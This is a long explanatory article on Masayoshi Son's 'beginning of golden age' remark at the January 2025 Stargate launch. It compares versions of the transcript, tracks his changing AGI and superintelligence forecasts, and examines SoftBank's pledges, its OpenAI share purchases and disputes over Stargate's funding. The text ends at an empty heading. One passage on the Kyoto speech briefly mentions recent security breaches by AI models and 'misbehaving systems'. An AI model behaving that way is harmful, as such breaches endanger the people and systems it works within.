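# Masayoshi Son's "beginning of golden age" remark at the Stargate launch, January 2025

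## What Son said at the White House on 21 January 2025

Masayoshi Son, chairman and chief executive of the Japanese company SoftBank Group, spoke of "the beginning of golden age" at the White House on 21 January 2025, Donald Trump's first full day back as president. He was there for the launch of Stargate, an artificial intelligence (AI) venture, and stood with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Larry Ellison, founder and executive chairman of the software company Oracle. Son founded SoftBank in his twenties and made it an investment company. *Masa Son* (2025), an AFP profile published by Arab News, traces his reputation to early bets on Yahoo and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, and lists some spectacular failures. SoftBank also owns most of Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone.

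The Stargate venture was a new American company that would build data centres for AI, starting in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI's statement, quoted by the law and policy site Just Security, named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as the company's first equity funders. SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. OpenAI later used the name Stargate for a programme of data-centre projects, regardless of who owns or pays for them. A building in that programme may have no connection to the company Son announced, so it does not by itself show that he delivered what he promised.

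Son also used two technical terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which he calls ASI. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and ASI is AI far beyond human ability. In a letter to shareholders seven months before the launch, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) described ASI as ten thousand times more intelligent than humans.

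### The speech in order

The White House released a transcript the next day. In the American Presidency Project's text, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Son speaks fewer than three hundred words, including several about a footstool that an aide had put behind the lectern for him.

Son began by saying that he had promised Trump $100 billion of investment in December, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he was now back with $500 billion. He gave the golden age as the reason for the larger sum. He started to explain, then broke off and credited Trump, saying "as you say yesterday, this is the beginning of golden age". Trump repeated the last two words. Son added "of America", called the venture "one great example", and asked whether that was right. Trump said he hoped so.

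Son's "yesterday" refers to Trump's inauguration. In The White House's *The Inaugural Address* (2025), Trump declared near the start that "the golden age of America begins right now", and he ended with "our golden age has just begun". The earlier line is closer to Son's remark because it mentions both the beginning and the country. The dashes in the transcript suggest that Son said "of America" as part of a single sentence that Trump talked over, not in response to Trump's interjection.

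A moment later Son said "This is the beginning of golden age" again. This time he didn't name Trump or America, but both before and after the remark he said that the partners would not have decided to invest if Trump had lost. He then gave the timetable as the next four years, "within your term".

He then listed the partners and said the project was "not just for business". It would help people's lives, as Ellison had just argued with examples from medicine, and help solve problems that people could not have solved without AI. "I think AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, but AGI was not the goal. After AGI, he said, "artificial superintelligence will come to solve the issues" that mankind would never have thought it could solve. He closed by saying, "Well, this is the beginning of our golden age."

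### The versions in circulation

Most readers saw only a sentence or two of the speech in a news story, and what Son seemed to be talking about depended a good deal on which sentences the story quoted.

The Associated Press quoted Son most exactly. *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (Boak and Miller, 2025) quoted "This is the beginning of golden age" without the missing article, as Son had spoken it, and explained that he was referring to Trump's claim about his own return to office. The AFP report printed by Arab News changed the wording to "the beginning of a golden age for America", though Son had said neither "a" nor "for". It also left out "as you say yesterday", so the slogan reads as Son's own. AFP then moved straight on to his forecast of AGI, although in the speech he said "of America" long before he mentioned AGI.

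*SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025), published in Fortune, quoted a shortened version of the passage on AGI and superintelligence. It also said that Son "declared the dawn of a new golden age", which is a fair paraphrase of his last sentence. But it omitted his two earlier mentions of a golden age, both addressed to Trump, so someone who read only this story would think the golden age was the product of superintelligence.

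Just Security misquotes Son. It places a full stop after "superintelligence" and begins the next sentence with "We'll come to solve the issues". Son claimed that superintelligence would solve the issues, but the misquotation assigns that role to "we", presumably the companies or mankind, and leaves "superintelligence" as a fragment. In the same article, Son promises his $500 billion within five years; in the transcript, the period is four years.

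The Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts, left out the most. Its text goes straight from Trump's request for $200 billion to the remark that the partners would not have decided to do this, omitting the acknowledgement of Trump and the words "of America". It also has Son telling the president "You wouldn't have decided unless you won", which makes no sense as a remark to Trump, who had won.

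The White House text is preferable for reasons beyond its official status. Its editors marked a correction where Trump said "million" for "billion" but left Son's dropped articles alone, which suggests that they were not polishing his speech. Boak and Miller's story and Gerut's were both online by about 7:15 that evening, before the transcript came out. Boak and Miller's golden age quotation matches the transcript word for word, and Gerut also has superintelligence doing the solving. Official records can still contain errors. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025) puts the event in the East Room, while AFP's photo captions put it in the Roosevelt Room. Readers can check the exact wording against the recording, which PBS hosts on the same page as the AP story.

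The safest short quotation is "This is the beginning of golden age", with no "a" before "golden". Where there is room, "as you say yesterday, this is the beginning of golden age … of America" is better because it shows Son crediting the phrase to Trump.

### A compliment or a forecast

The order of Son's sentences suggests that, for most of the speech, he was using the phrase to praise Trump's America rather than to predict what AI would bring. He used it twice within roughly his first hundred words, before he had said anything about what AI could do. The first time, he attributed it to Trump and offered the venture as an example of the golden age. This implies that the golden age had begun the day before, and that AI investment was one of its early results rather than its cause. The second time, he used the phrase while expressing gratitude for the election result.

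The closing line is harder to interpret. By then Son had stopped saying "you" and "your", and his "we" had widened from the investors to people in general, who could not have solved certain problems alone. Directly after that, "our golden age" naturally reads as mankind's, brought about by superintelligence. But Trump had used the same three words in the last line of his inaugural address, and Son may simply have been ending his remarks the same way. Son began the sentence with "Well", which sounds more like wrapping up than drawing a conclusion, though this is weak evidence for the second reading.

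Son's 2024 letter to shareholders and the one he wrote two years later both describe a turning point in human history, but neither contains the phrase "golden age". In the later letter, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) imagined people looking back decades from now and saying "That was the beginning of the ASI era". So Son habitually says that something vast is beginning, but the phrase "golden age" came from Trump. Trump treated it as his own when he told the room, a few minutes after Son finished, that "it's going to be the golden age of America".

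On balance, Son's remark was a compliment with a forecast at the end. The transcript supports that reading because it records his words, their order and the person he was addressing. It cannot show whether he believed the flattery. Son also said that the partners "signed" the day before, but the transcript cannot show what they signed or whether the money existed.

### "Very, very soon"

Son forecast AGI at the White House without giving a date, though he had given timeframes in earlier forecasts. In 2017 he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would pass human intelligence within three decades, as *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported. By October 2023 he expected AGI within ten years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank CEO predicts artificial general intelligence within 10 years* (2023). Quartz reported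 that he said three to five years at SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, and he shortened this to two or three years in a speech that October, which Bloomberg (2024) covered.

Thirteen days later, on 3 February 2025, Son told an event for Japanese business leaders in Tokyo, "I now realize that AGI would come much earlier", as quoted in BGR's *Masa Son says AGI will be here even sooner than expected* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025) gives the forecast that AGI would arrive in much less than two years and that large corporations in Japan would be the first to use it.

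Son's AGI forecast may have shortened so quickly because he adopted a less demanding definition of AGI. Heise's *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon* suggested that he might have taken over Altman's understanding of the term. The setting gives the idea some support. SoftBank and OpenAI had called the executives together to announce Cristal intelligence, a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) for large companies, and a joint venture to sell it. SoftBank's (2025) account of the day described the agents at length and quoted Son comparing a company without them to a country without electricity, but left out his AGI forecast.

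Son's definition of AGI had kept changing. In October 2023 he said it would be ten times more intelligent than all of humanity put together. In the letter of June 2024 it would be only "as great as any human genius", and at the shareholder meeting that month it was one to ten times smarter than humans. OpenAI's definition, which BGR quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". BGR also describes a definition agreed between OpenAI and Microsoft that is based on $100 billion of profit. These definitions test different things. An AI could outdo every human genius without earning much, or make a fortune while failing at half of what an office worker does. Without a shared definition, two people can agree on everything the systems do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

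Son's forecast looks rather good against some later facts. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits until early 2025, about when Son spoke. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be instrumental in creating itself, because the team had used early versions to diagnose training runs and evaluate tests. In October, according to 卜 in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that armies of digital agents could already help researchers compress years of work into tens of hours. Kratsios was promoting a government initiative at the time, so his figure deserves less weight than the other two.

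In programming, at least, the prospect Son described in January 2025 turned out not to be distant. But programming is only one occupation, and OpenAI's definition covers most of them. Anthropic also said in June 2026 that it did not yet have an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Son's "very, very soon" has no deadline, so it is hard to prove wrong. The Tokyo deadline, taken literally, runs out in February 2027.

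### Superintelligence, before and after

Son's forecast date for superintelligence has moved forward even faster than his date for AGI. In October 2023 he predicted it in twenty years, around 2043. Eight months later, in the 2024 letter, he wrote "about ten years", or roughly 2034. In June 2026 he told CNBC, in an interview that Quartz summarised, "Now, I say it's coming in the next two years", or by 2028.

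Son gave the odd explanation that his real estimate in 2024 had been four years, although he had said ten in public. Four years from 2024 is also 2028, so by his own account his private estimate has not changed. A private estimate cannot be checked after the event, and the admission counts against his record because it means he did not believe at least one of the dates he gave in public.

Son has also changed his figure for how much smarter than humans AI will be. Fanatical Futurist (2026), which reposts the CNBC interview, reports his prediction that in the next couple of years AI will be smarter than humans in 70% to 80% of subjects, and in those perhaps ten times smarter than average people. Ten times is a thousandth of the ten thousand times he gave as the mark of superintelligence in 2024, and falls within the range he then gave for AGI. His later definitions give no number. SoftBank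 Group (2025) described ASI as artificial intelligence "that surpasses the human brain", and in the 2026 letter Son asked for superintelligence "guided by wisdom". He also wrote there, at 68, that bringing ASI to life was the challenge for his seventies, so he did not think it had arrived.

The examples given at the White House of problems AI would solve were nearly all medical. Altman predicted that diseases would be cured at an unprecedented rate, and Ellison described a cancer vaccine that robots could make for a single patient in about 48 hours. In his 2024 letter, written after his father's death from cancer and his mother's stroke, Son had said that ASI would find ways to prevent such illnesses, cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of their level, and save people from the anguish of earthquakes and pandemics. He thought AGI would probably not be enough for the diseases, since it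 only substitutes for human intelligence. The letter sets a far more demanding standard than his sentence in Washington. A machine that proved an old mathematical conjecture might well have solved something nobody thought solvable, without preventing any of the harms the letter lists.

By Son's account, the items on that list were still to come in October 2026. nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), a summary published that month of an undated interview, reports that he predicted longer lives through AI and robotics and described the change as an evolution that would end in a "big step up" for humanity. In a speech in Kyoto on 4 October, 卜 reports, he said AI programs would not be ready to help robots and other devices act in the physical world until the following year.

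The Kyoto speech also drew attention for Son's warning that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He said countries would have to build trust in one another to control it: "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." Bloomberg reported this the same day. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, relays the report and notes that Bloomberg found the remark uncharacteristic and reported it in the context of recent security breaches by AI models. At the White House, Son had said that superintelligence "will come" and solve things, without mentioning any danger or who would control it.

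Despite the warning, Son argued for speeding up AI in the interview that nextbigwhat summarised. He proposed handling cyberattacks and misbehaving systems with "good" AI agents and with rules like those for driving. He also still associated with much the same circle as in January 2025. Kratsios, who shared the stage with him in Kyoto, was there to launch the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a declaration that seventeen countries had endorsed.

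## What was pledged, and what SoftBank has paid

The $500 billion that Son promised at the White House was his third investment pledge to Trump, and by far the largest. In December 2016, before Trump's first term, he promised that SoftBank would invest $50 billion in the United States and create 50,000 jobs. In December 2024, with Trump again president-elect, he said he would "double down" with $100 billion and 100,000 jobs, as Arab News recounted. Boak and Miller reported that this second pledge covered four years.

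It is hard to establish whether Son kept his 2016 promise. He launched his $100 billion Vision Fund the following year with huge sums from Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, and Boak and Miller counted a large stake in the office-sharing company WeWork towards the $50 billion. WeWork was a bad investment and went bankrupt, but that does not prove Son broke his promise, because the money was still invested. Neither Arab News nor Boak and Miller gave the total SoftBank invested in America during that term or the number of jobs created, and both figures are needed to judge whether he kept the promise.

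### How firm the $500 billion was

In The American Presidency Project's transcript, Trump said that the new company "will invest $500 billion at least", whereas Son promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately, "with a goal of making $500 billion" within four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, says that the venture "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and that the two companies would begin deploying $100 billion at once. The lead partners therefore committed only to start deploying the first $100 billion, and gave no date for finishing.

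It is also unclear how much the partners had signed. Son told Trump they had signed the day before, but the joint statement said they were evaluating more sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", meaning the binding contracts that follow preliminary ones. The phrase may refer to deals for land and buildings rather than the deal among the partners, in which case Son was right. Either way, some of the binding contracts behind the $500 billion had not yet been signed.

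Son and Trump also disagreed about what the figure included. Son said that $100 billion had become $200 billion at Trump's urging and was now $500 billion, so the new number replaced the old ones. A few minutes later Trump said that the $500 billion came "in addition to a separate pledge between $100 and $200 billion" from Son. The total is therefore $500 billion by Son's account and $600 billion to $700 billion by Trump's. Son's version deserves more weight because he was making the promise, but it compared SoftBank's own December promise with a sum pledged by a company with four founding investors. Son did not say how much of the $500 billion would be SoftBank's.

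Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. Trump's sum would need $150 billion to $175 billion a year. SoftBank's net sales for the year to March 2026 were $48.8 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), and at the end of March 2025, ten weeks after the launch, the group held ¥3.7 trillion in cash, or about $25 billion. Boak and Miller noted that the investment firm Blackstone had estimated in October 2024 that the United States would see $1 trillion of data-centre investment over five years. Stargate alone would have made up more than 60% of that estimate's average of $200 billion a year.

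Trump promised over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", the number Son had given in December for a fifth of the investment. Nolan (2025), in *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*, found the 100,000 figure in Oracle's statement too. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, and Altman used the same figure at the lectern, but they gave no date. Son gave no number in his speech. His two earlier promises each work out at $1 million per job, and Trump's launch figures at $5 million. The higher figure may be more realistic, because equipment makes up so much of the cost of a data centre. Neither Trump nor the joint statement distinguished temporary construction jobs from permanent ones.

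### What "financial responsibility" covers

The joint statement gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" for the venture. This most naturally means that SoftBank has to find the money, by putting in some equity (money for ownership) and arranging for other investors and lenders to supply the rest. The phrase does not imply that SoftBank has to provide most of it, and could cover anything from guaranteeing the whole $500 billion to merely introducing the venture to banks. The statement gave no sum for any partner, no split between equity and debt and no payment dates, and it left open who would make up a shortfall.

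Analysts quoted by Arab News the next day assumed that SoftBank would need outside funding. Kirk Boodry of Astris Advisory expected SoftBank to bring in outside partners, probably from the Middle East, and to sell assets. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors asked where the money would come from unless SoftBank sold its stake in Arm.

At 31 March 2026, SoftBank Group's accounts listed commitments of ¥3.2 trillion ($20.3 billion) to buy goods, services and investments, and a further $30 billion for OpenAI shares. The first figure included ¥448,741 million for joint ventures, exactly the amount SoftBank still owed to GreenBox Systems, a warehouse-automation business, which leaves nothing in that total for Stargate. The list excludes commitments that depend on regulatory approval or certain other conditions, so it could omit a conditional promise to Stargate, but an unconditional promise of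 tens of billions of dollars to a joint venture should have appeared.

### "Unless you won"

Son told Trump, who had been back in office for one day, that the partners "wouldn't have decided unless you won". Ellison, speaking just before him, had said that the first data centres were already under construction in Texas. He said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up and that the site would expand to twenty. Boak and Miller pointed out that the project went back to 2024, under Joe Biden, and that the news site The Information had reported on it that March, eight months before the election. SoftBank had also been investing in OpenAI since September 2024, before the vote.

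The plan existed before the election, so the election cannot have been the reason for it. Son may have meant only that, under another president, SoftBank would not have joined or the partners would not have aimed for $500 billion. The dates are consistent with this, since he made his $100 billion promise after the election and said the signing took place on inauguration day. But the only evidence that the election caused either decision is Son's own statement, made while thanking the president in public. Ellison thanked Trump just as warmly, saying the work would "simply be impossible" without him, but then described buildings that were already under construction.

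### The money that went to OpenAI

By far the largest payments SoftBank has disclosed since the launch went to OpenAI in exchange for shares. SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, of which it planned to pass $10 billion on to other investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It paid $7.5 billion of its own share in April. The remaining $22.5 billion was due later and depended on conditions, until an amendment in October allowed SoftBank to pay in full regardless. SoftBank paid it on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

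Two months later SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in equal installments in April, July and October 2026. According to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), this brings its total to $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. SoftBank committed $60 billion of that in the two agreements it signed after the White House launch.

SoftBank raised part of the money by selling assets. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion, intending some of the proceeds for OpenAI, as Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reported. For the 2026 payments it borrowed from banks. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced a $40 billion bridge loan facility, which is short-term borrowing meant to be replaced with longer-term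 finance. Five banks provided it without security, with repayment due within a year. On 1 April and again on 1 July, SoftBank borrowed $10 billion from it and paid OpenAI $10 billion, as SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records.

SoftBank then had to replace the bridge loan. It was due to repay the last $25.9 billion on 15 September, and about 20 banks had just committed $11.87 billion to a new two-year loan, according to *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few weeks earlier, SoftBank had also signed a $10 billion loan, which Stanciuc calls a margin loan backed by its OpenAI stake. However, *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that SoftBank has not formally pledged the shares and that the lenders' security is a cash account. If the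 shares lose enough value, the borrower may still have to add cash or repay the loan, so SoftBank runs much the same risk.

SoftBank's results of 10 November 2026 showed that it had raised $56.5 billion between July and September, its highest total for any quarter, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), which cited Reuters. The total included the $11.87 billion loan, $10 billion of dollar bonds and ¥1 trillion of yen bonds. SoftBank also increased a loan secured on its Arm shares by $5 billion, to about $25 billion. Anvarzadeh had thought that SoftBank would have to sell Arm, but it has borrowed against Arm instead. Boodry had forecast asset sales, and SoftBank did sell Nvidia shares.

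SoftBank needed $25.9 billion of the $56.5 billion to repay the bridge loan, so not all of it was extra money. Even so, its financing costs for the quarter more than doubled to ¥462 billion, and it made a net loss of ¥1.1 trillion, about $7 billion. SoftBank defends the spending by pointing to the value of what it bought. According to Singh, it had put in $54.6 billion by the end of September, before the last payment, and valued the shares at $99.6 billion. But that $45 billion gain is unrealised, and SoftBank has to pay its interest in cash.

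### Why OpenAI shares are not Stargate

SoftBank's $64.6 billion bought shares in OpenAI, which trains AI models and sells access to them, rather than a stake in the Stargate venture, which was formed to build data centres. OpenAI can spend the money on salaries, research or computing, and the purchase gave SoftBank no ownership of the data centres.

SoftBank connects its purchases of OpenAI shares to Stargate. Its Financial Report says that OpenAI needs massive computing power, that the Stargate project is the means of providing it, and that SoftBank bought the shares partly "in alignment with the initiative". Some of the money may well have reached data centres, because OpenAI helps fund the venture and also pays for computing elsewhere. SoftBank's accounts cannot show how much, since they record what SoftBank paid and owes, not what OpenAI did with the money. Counting both the share purchases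 and OpenAI's spending of that money towards the $500 billion would count the same dollars twice.

The $60 billion paid since the launch would be 12% of the goal even if all of it counted. At an even pace, the venture would have needed roughly $230 billion by November 2026. The share purchases compare much better with Son's December 2024 promise, which was SoftBank's own and covered American projects in general. To keep an even pace on that promise, SoftBank would have needed to invest about $48 billion by the same date, and it has paid more than that. This assumes that shares in an American company count as investment in America, as Boak and Miller did when they counted the WeWork stake.

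### Payments into the venture and into data centres

SoftBank's disclosures show little sign of money going into the venture itself. The Financial Report lists transactions with companies and people connected to SoftBank in the year to March 2026. The list includes $226 million paid into GreenBox and an item as small as ¥7 million (about $44,000) for the use of equipment by Son's companies, but no payment to a Stargate company. At the end of March 2026, SoftBank valued all its holdings in joint ventures and associates (companies it influences without controlling) at ¥739 billion, or $4.6 billion. If the venture was one of them, SoftBank's share of it was worth less than 5% of the $100 billion that Son had said they would start deploying immediately.

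This evidence is not conclusive. If SoftBank controlled the venture, it would consolidate the venture's accounts into its own, and no payment between them would appear. A stake held through the Vision Fund would appear under a different heading. The accounts also exclude any money from Oracle, MGX and outside lenders, so a small SoftBank payment would not prove that the venture had no money.

By 30 September 2026, SoftBank had paid ¥1.5 trillion ($9.48 billion) towards power-generation equipment for AI data-centre projects in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). This is the clearest evidence that SoftBank itself, rather than the company that will use the infrastructure, has put money into American AI infrastructure. The buyer was Silver Bands 7 LLC, a SoftBank subsidiary, according to 界面新闻's *软银调整美国AI数据中心发电设备采购计划，确认5972亿日元损失*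 (2026), and not the company Son announced at the White House.

SoftBank has already lost much of this money. It changed its plans and recorded a loss of ¥597.2 billion, made up of ¥457.0 billion in advances it could not recover and ¥140.2 billion for altering and settling contracts. It may get back up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years if it buys more equipment. Yoshimitsu Goto, the finance chief, said competition for power equipment had forced SoftBank to buy before settling the long-term specifications, 凤凰网 reported.

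It is less certain which projects the equipment was for. In its filing, SoftBank listed the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, where OpenAI is to be the tenant, among the projects it had meant to supply. But *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that SoftBank first linked the loss to Ohio and then called it "completely unrelated". The filing and the later denial could both be true if SoftBank ordered equipment for several sites and cancelled only what it had meant for sites other than Ohio. The filing is the better source for what the equipment was meant for.

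SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer of power plants and data-centre campuses, is also drawing money from other companies. OpenAI has committed $500 million to it, according to Air Freight News, and Nvidia has promised $3 billion. SoftBank is not paying these sums, though they fit its "financial responsibility" if that includes raising capital from others. SB Energy plans to own the Ohio data-centre site, while a separate SoftBank affiliate develops the gas-fired power plants. SB Energy told investors in its share-sale filing that those plants had not yet been financed or built, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing*.

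## Doubts about the money and the partnership

People began to doubt Stargate within hours of the launch, when Elon Musk said that the partners did not have the money. Insiders later told reporters that the partners could not agree on how to run the venture. By 2026 investors were asking whether AI data centres would ever earn back their cost. Commentators often merge these doubts, but any one of them could be right while the others are wrong. The partners could have enough money and work well together, for example, and still build data centres that lose money.

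### Musk and Altman

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in January 2025 he also led Trump's cost-cutting effort. He replied to OpenAI's announcement on his social network, X, on the night of the launch. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote. He added, without naming a source, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority."

Musk may well have heard something, since he worked with the White House and had raised billions for his own AI company, xAI. He also had strong reasons to talk Stargate down. *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) recounts that he co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 after it refused to let him take control, and by 2025 was suing both OpenAI and Altman while xAI competed with them.

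Altman replied the next day. He called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time", then wrote that the claim about SoftBank was "wrong, as you surely know" and invited him to visit the first site, in Texas. He added that what is great for the country "isn't always what's optimal for your companies". Altman knew more about the funding than almost anyone, but he needed investors and lenders to believe in it. He gave no figure, and the invitation was little evidence that SoftBank had the money.

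SoftBank declined to comment, according to NBC DFW's *Musk undercuts Trump on Stargate AI investment announcement*. An unnamed person familiar with the project called Musk's post "far off base" and blamed it on his testy relationship with Altman.

In Davos, CNBC asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about the posts. "Look, all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion," he said, referring to Microsoft's own spending plan for the year. *Satya Nadella says he’s ’good for $80 billion’* (Pringle, 2025) reports that Musk shared the clip and commented, "On the other hand, Satya definitely does have the money". Nadella had just said that he was not "in the details" of what the partners were investing, so he was vouching for Microsoft and not commenting on SoftBank's finances, though his joke sounds like a dig at Stargate.

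Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives. When a reporter asked Trump on 23 January whether Musk's criticism upset him, he said it did not: "He hates one of the people in the deal." That suggests a motive for Musk's criticism but does not show that he was wrong. Trump himself was less firm than Leavitt about whether the partners had the money. He said "I don't know if they do", according to techyes' *Sam altman stargate ai data center plan hype funding*, and added that they, not the government, were putting it up. The same article quotes Rene Haas, the head of Arm, calling Stargate's backing "quite solid". Haas may have known a good deal about the backing, but SoftBank owned about 90% of Arm.

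### What "secured" could mean

Musk had reason to know that the word "secured" matters. In 2018 he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The American markets regulator accused him of fraud, and he paid a $20 million penalty to settle, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). For SoftBank and Stargate, "secured" could refer to cash SoftBank already held, money it had made a binding commitment to invest, or money it could raise.

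If Musk meant cash, he was wrong about SoftBank. The company held ¥3.8 trillion (about $25 billion) at the end of September 2024 and almost the same amount six months later, so it probably held about that much when he wrote. His broader statement that "they" lacked the money was true of cash. SoftBank's whole balance would have covered about a quarter of the first $100 billion, and Bloomberg wrote that the company did not have the cash on hand to deliver on Son's pledge. But hardly anyone pays for data centres entirely out of cash, so this is a weak objection to the plan.

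The amount of money committed is harder to judge. The Information reported on 22 January that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion. OpenAI would get 40% of the venture, and SoftBank apparently the same. Oracle and MGX would add $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics' account of the report. That makes $45 billion of equity and leaves $55 billion of the first $100 billion to be raised, much of it through borrowing. The figures came from Altman, who gave them to colleagues on the day he publicly contradicted Musk. *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (New Straits Times, 2025) says Reuters got no immediate response from OpenAI or SoftBank.

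Other newspapers reported different amounts. The Financial Times put the initial commitment at about $15 billion each, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025), and The Wall Street Journal later reported $18 billion. In these reports, SoftBank was to put in well over $10 billion, but they do not establish that it had signed an agreement to provide the money by 21 January.

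The Financial Times' sources said the partners had not settled the funding. "They don't have the money committed," one of them told the paper, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump’s $500 Billion AI Project ‘Stargate’ Is Designed to Benefit*. Another described "a real intent to do this" but said people wanted to do "splashy things in the first week of Trump being in office". The companies declined to comment, according to heise's *Stargate project should only benefit OpenAI*. Gizmodo noted that these anonymous sources were making the same claim as Musk. If one of them was also his "good authority", his post and the newspaper's report are not independent evidence for the claim.

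Even so, Musk was probably right about committed money. OpenAI and SoftBank had said they were still finalising agreements, and SoftBank's accounts fourteen months later listed no unconditional promise to Stargate on anything like this scale. In January 2025, SoftBank could easily have been legally bound to provide less than $10 billion, and possibly nothing.

Musk was wrong if he meant that SoftBank could not raise $10 billion. SoftBank owned 90% of Arm, a stake worth about $144 billion at Arm's market value of about $160 billion, and could sell some of those shares or borrow against them. Bloomberg had also reported that SoftBank might use project finance, in which lenders are repaid from a project's future income, to turn tens of billions of dollars into hundreds of billions. By mid-September 2026, SoftBank had raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans that year, according to Stanciuc,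 who cited Bloomberg's data. But those lenders were financing SoftBank and its OpenAI shares, which is different from lending to a new data-centre company in January 2025.

Musk would have had a better case against OpenAI. It had raised only about $20 billion in total, partly in cloud computing credits, and Data Center Dynamics thought it would probably have to sell shares or borrow to pay its part. SoftBank then became its largest source of new money. If OpenAI meant to pay its $19 billion from SoftBank's investment in it, SoftBank was funding both companies' contributions.

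### The Wall Street Journal's report of July 2025

Six months after the launch, The Wall Street Journal reported that the new company "has yet to complete a single deal for a data center". It had promised to invest $100 billion immediately, but its goal was now one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. People familiar with the matter told the paper that SoftBank and OpenAI were at odds over important terms, including where to build. Climateer Investing's *SoftBank and OpenAI’s $500 Billion AI Project Struggles to Get Off Ground* (2025) reprints much of the article.

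One dispute concerned how many data centres would go on sites connected with SB Energy, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. Using those sites would bring business to SB Energy, in which SoftBank owned a stake, while OpenAI wanted computing power as soon as possible, wherever it could get it. OpenAI had already gone ahead without SoftBank, making deals with Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave for almost as much capacity as Stargate had promised for the year. SoftBank owned the trademark on the name Stargate, which OpenAI was using for Texas sites where SoftBank had no role.

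Many people read this story second-hand, and some of the retellings changed it. Oreskovic (2025), in *Stargate at the starting gate*, gave the immediate $100 billion as $100 million. The Decoder, a news site about AI, wrote that neither SoftBank nor OpenAI had secured a single data centre. The Journal had said this only of the company they founded together, and the same Journal article described how much capacity OpenAI had secured on its own. None of these retellings adds a new source to the Journal's.

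OpenAI and SoftBank responded in a joint statement that they were advancing projects in several states and "moving at hyperscale and speed". Altman, who had appeared by video at a SoftBank event the week before, called their relationship a "wonderful partnership". Neither the companies nor Altman named a completed deal in response, though that would have been the obvious way to rebut the report.

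Statements by two named executives also support the report. In June, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, had told investors that Stargate was not yet formed, The Decoder noted. In August, Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, said that long negotiations and decisions on locations had slowed the process, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2025). Goto's remark is the stronger evidence, because he was admitting a delay in his own company's project. Catz's company was about to announce a large contract with OpenAI that did not involve SoftBank, so she had less to lose by saying the joint venture did not yet exist.

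Musk took the July report as proof that he had been right. When a user reposted his line about the partners not having the money, he replied, "They simply don't", Asianet Newsable reported. But the Journal had described a disagreement about sites and terms, not a shortage of money, and the same article reported that SoftBank had committed $30 billion to OpenAI.

In September the companies announced that Stargate was "ahead of schedule". The announcement described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and counted the CoreWeave projects towards it (SoftBank, 2025), so the claim was about OpenAI's wider programme.

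### A venture without staff

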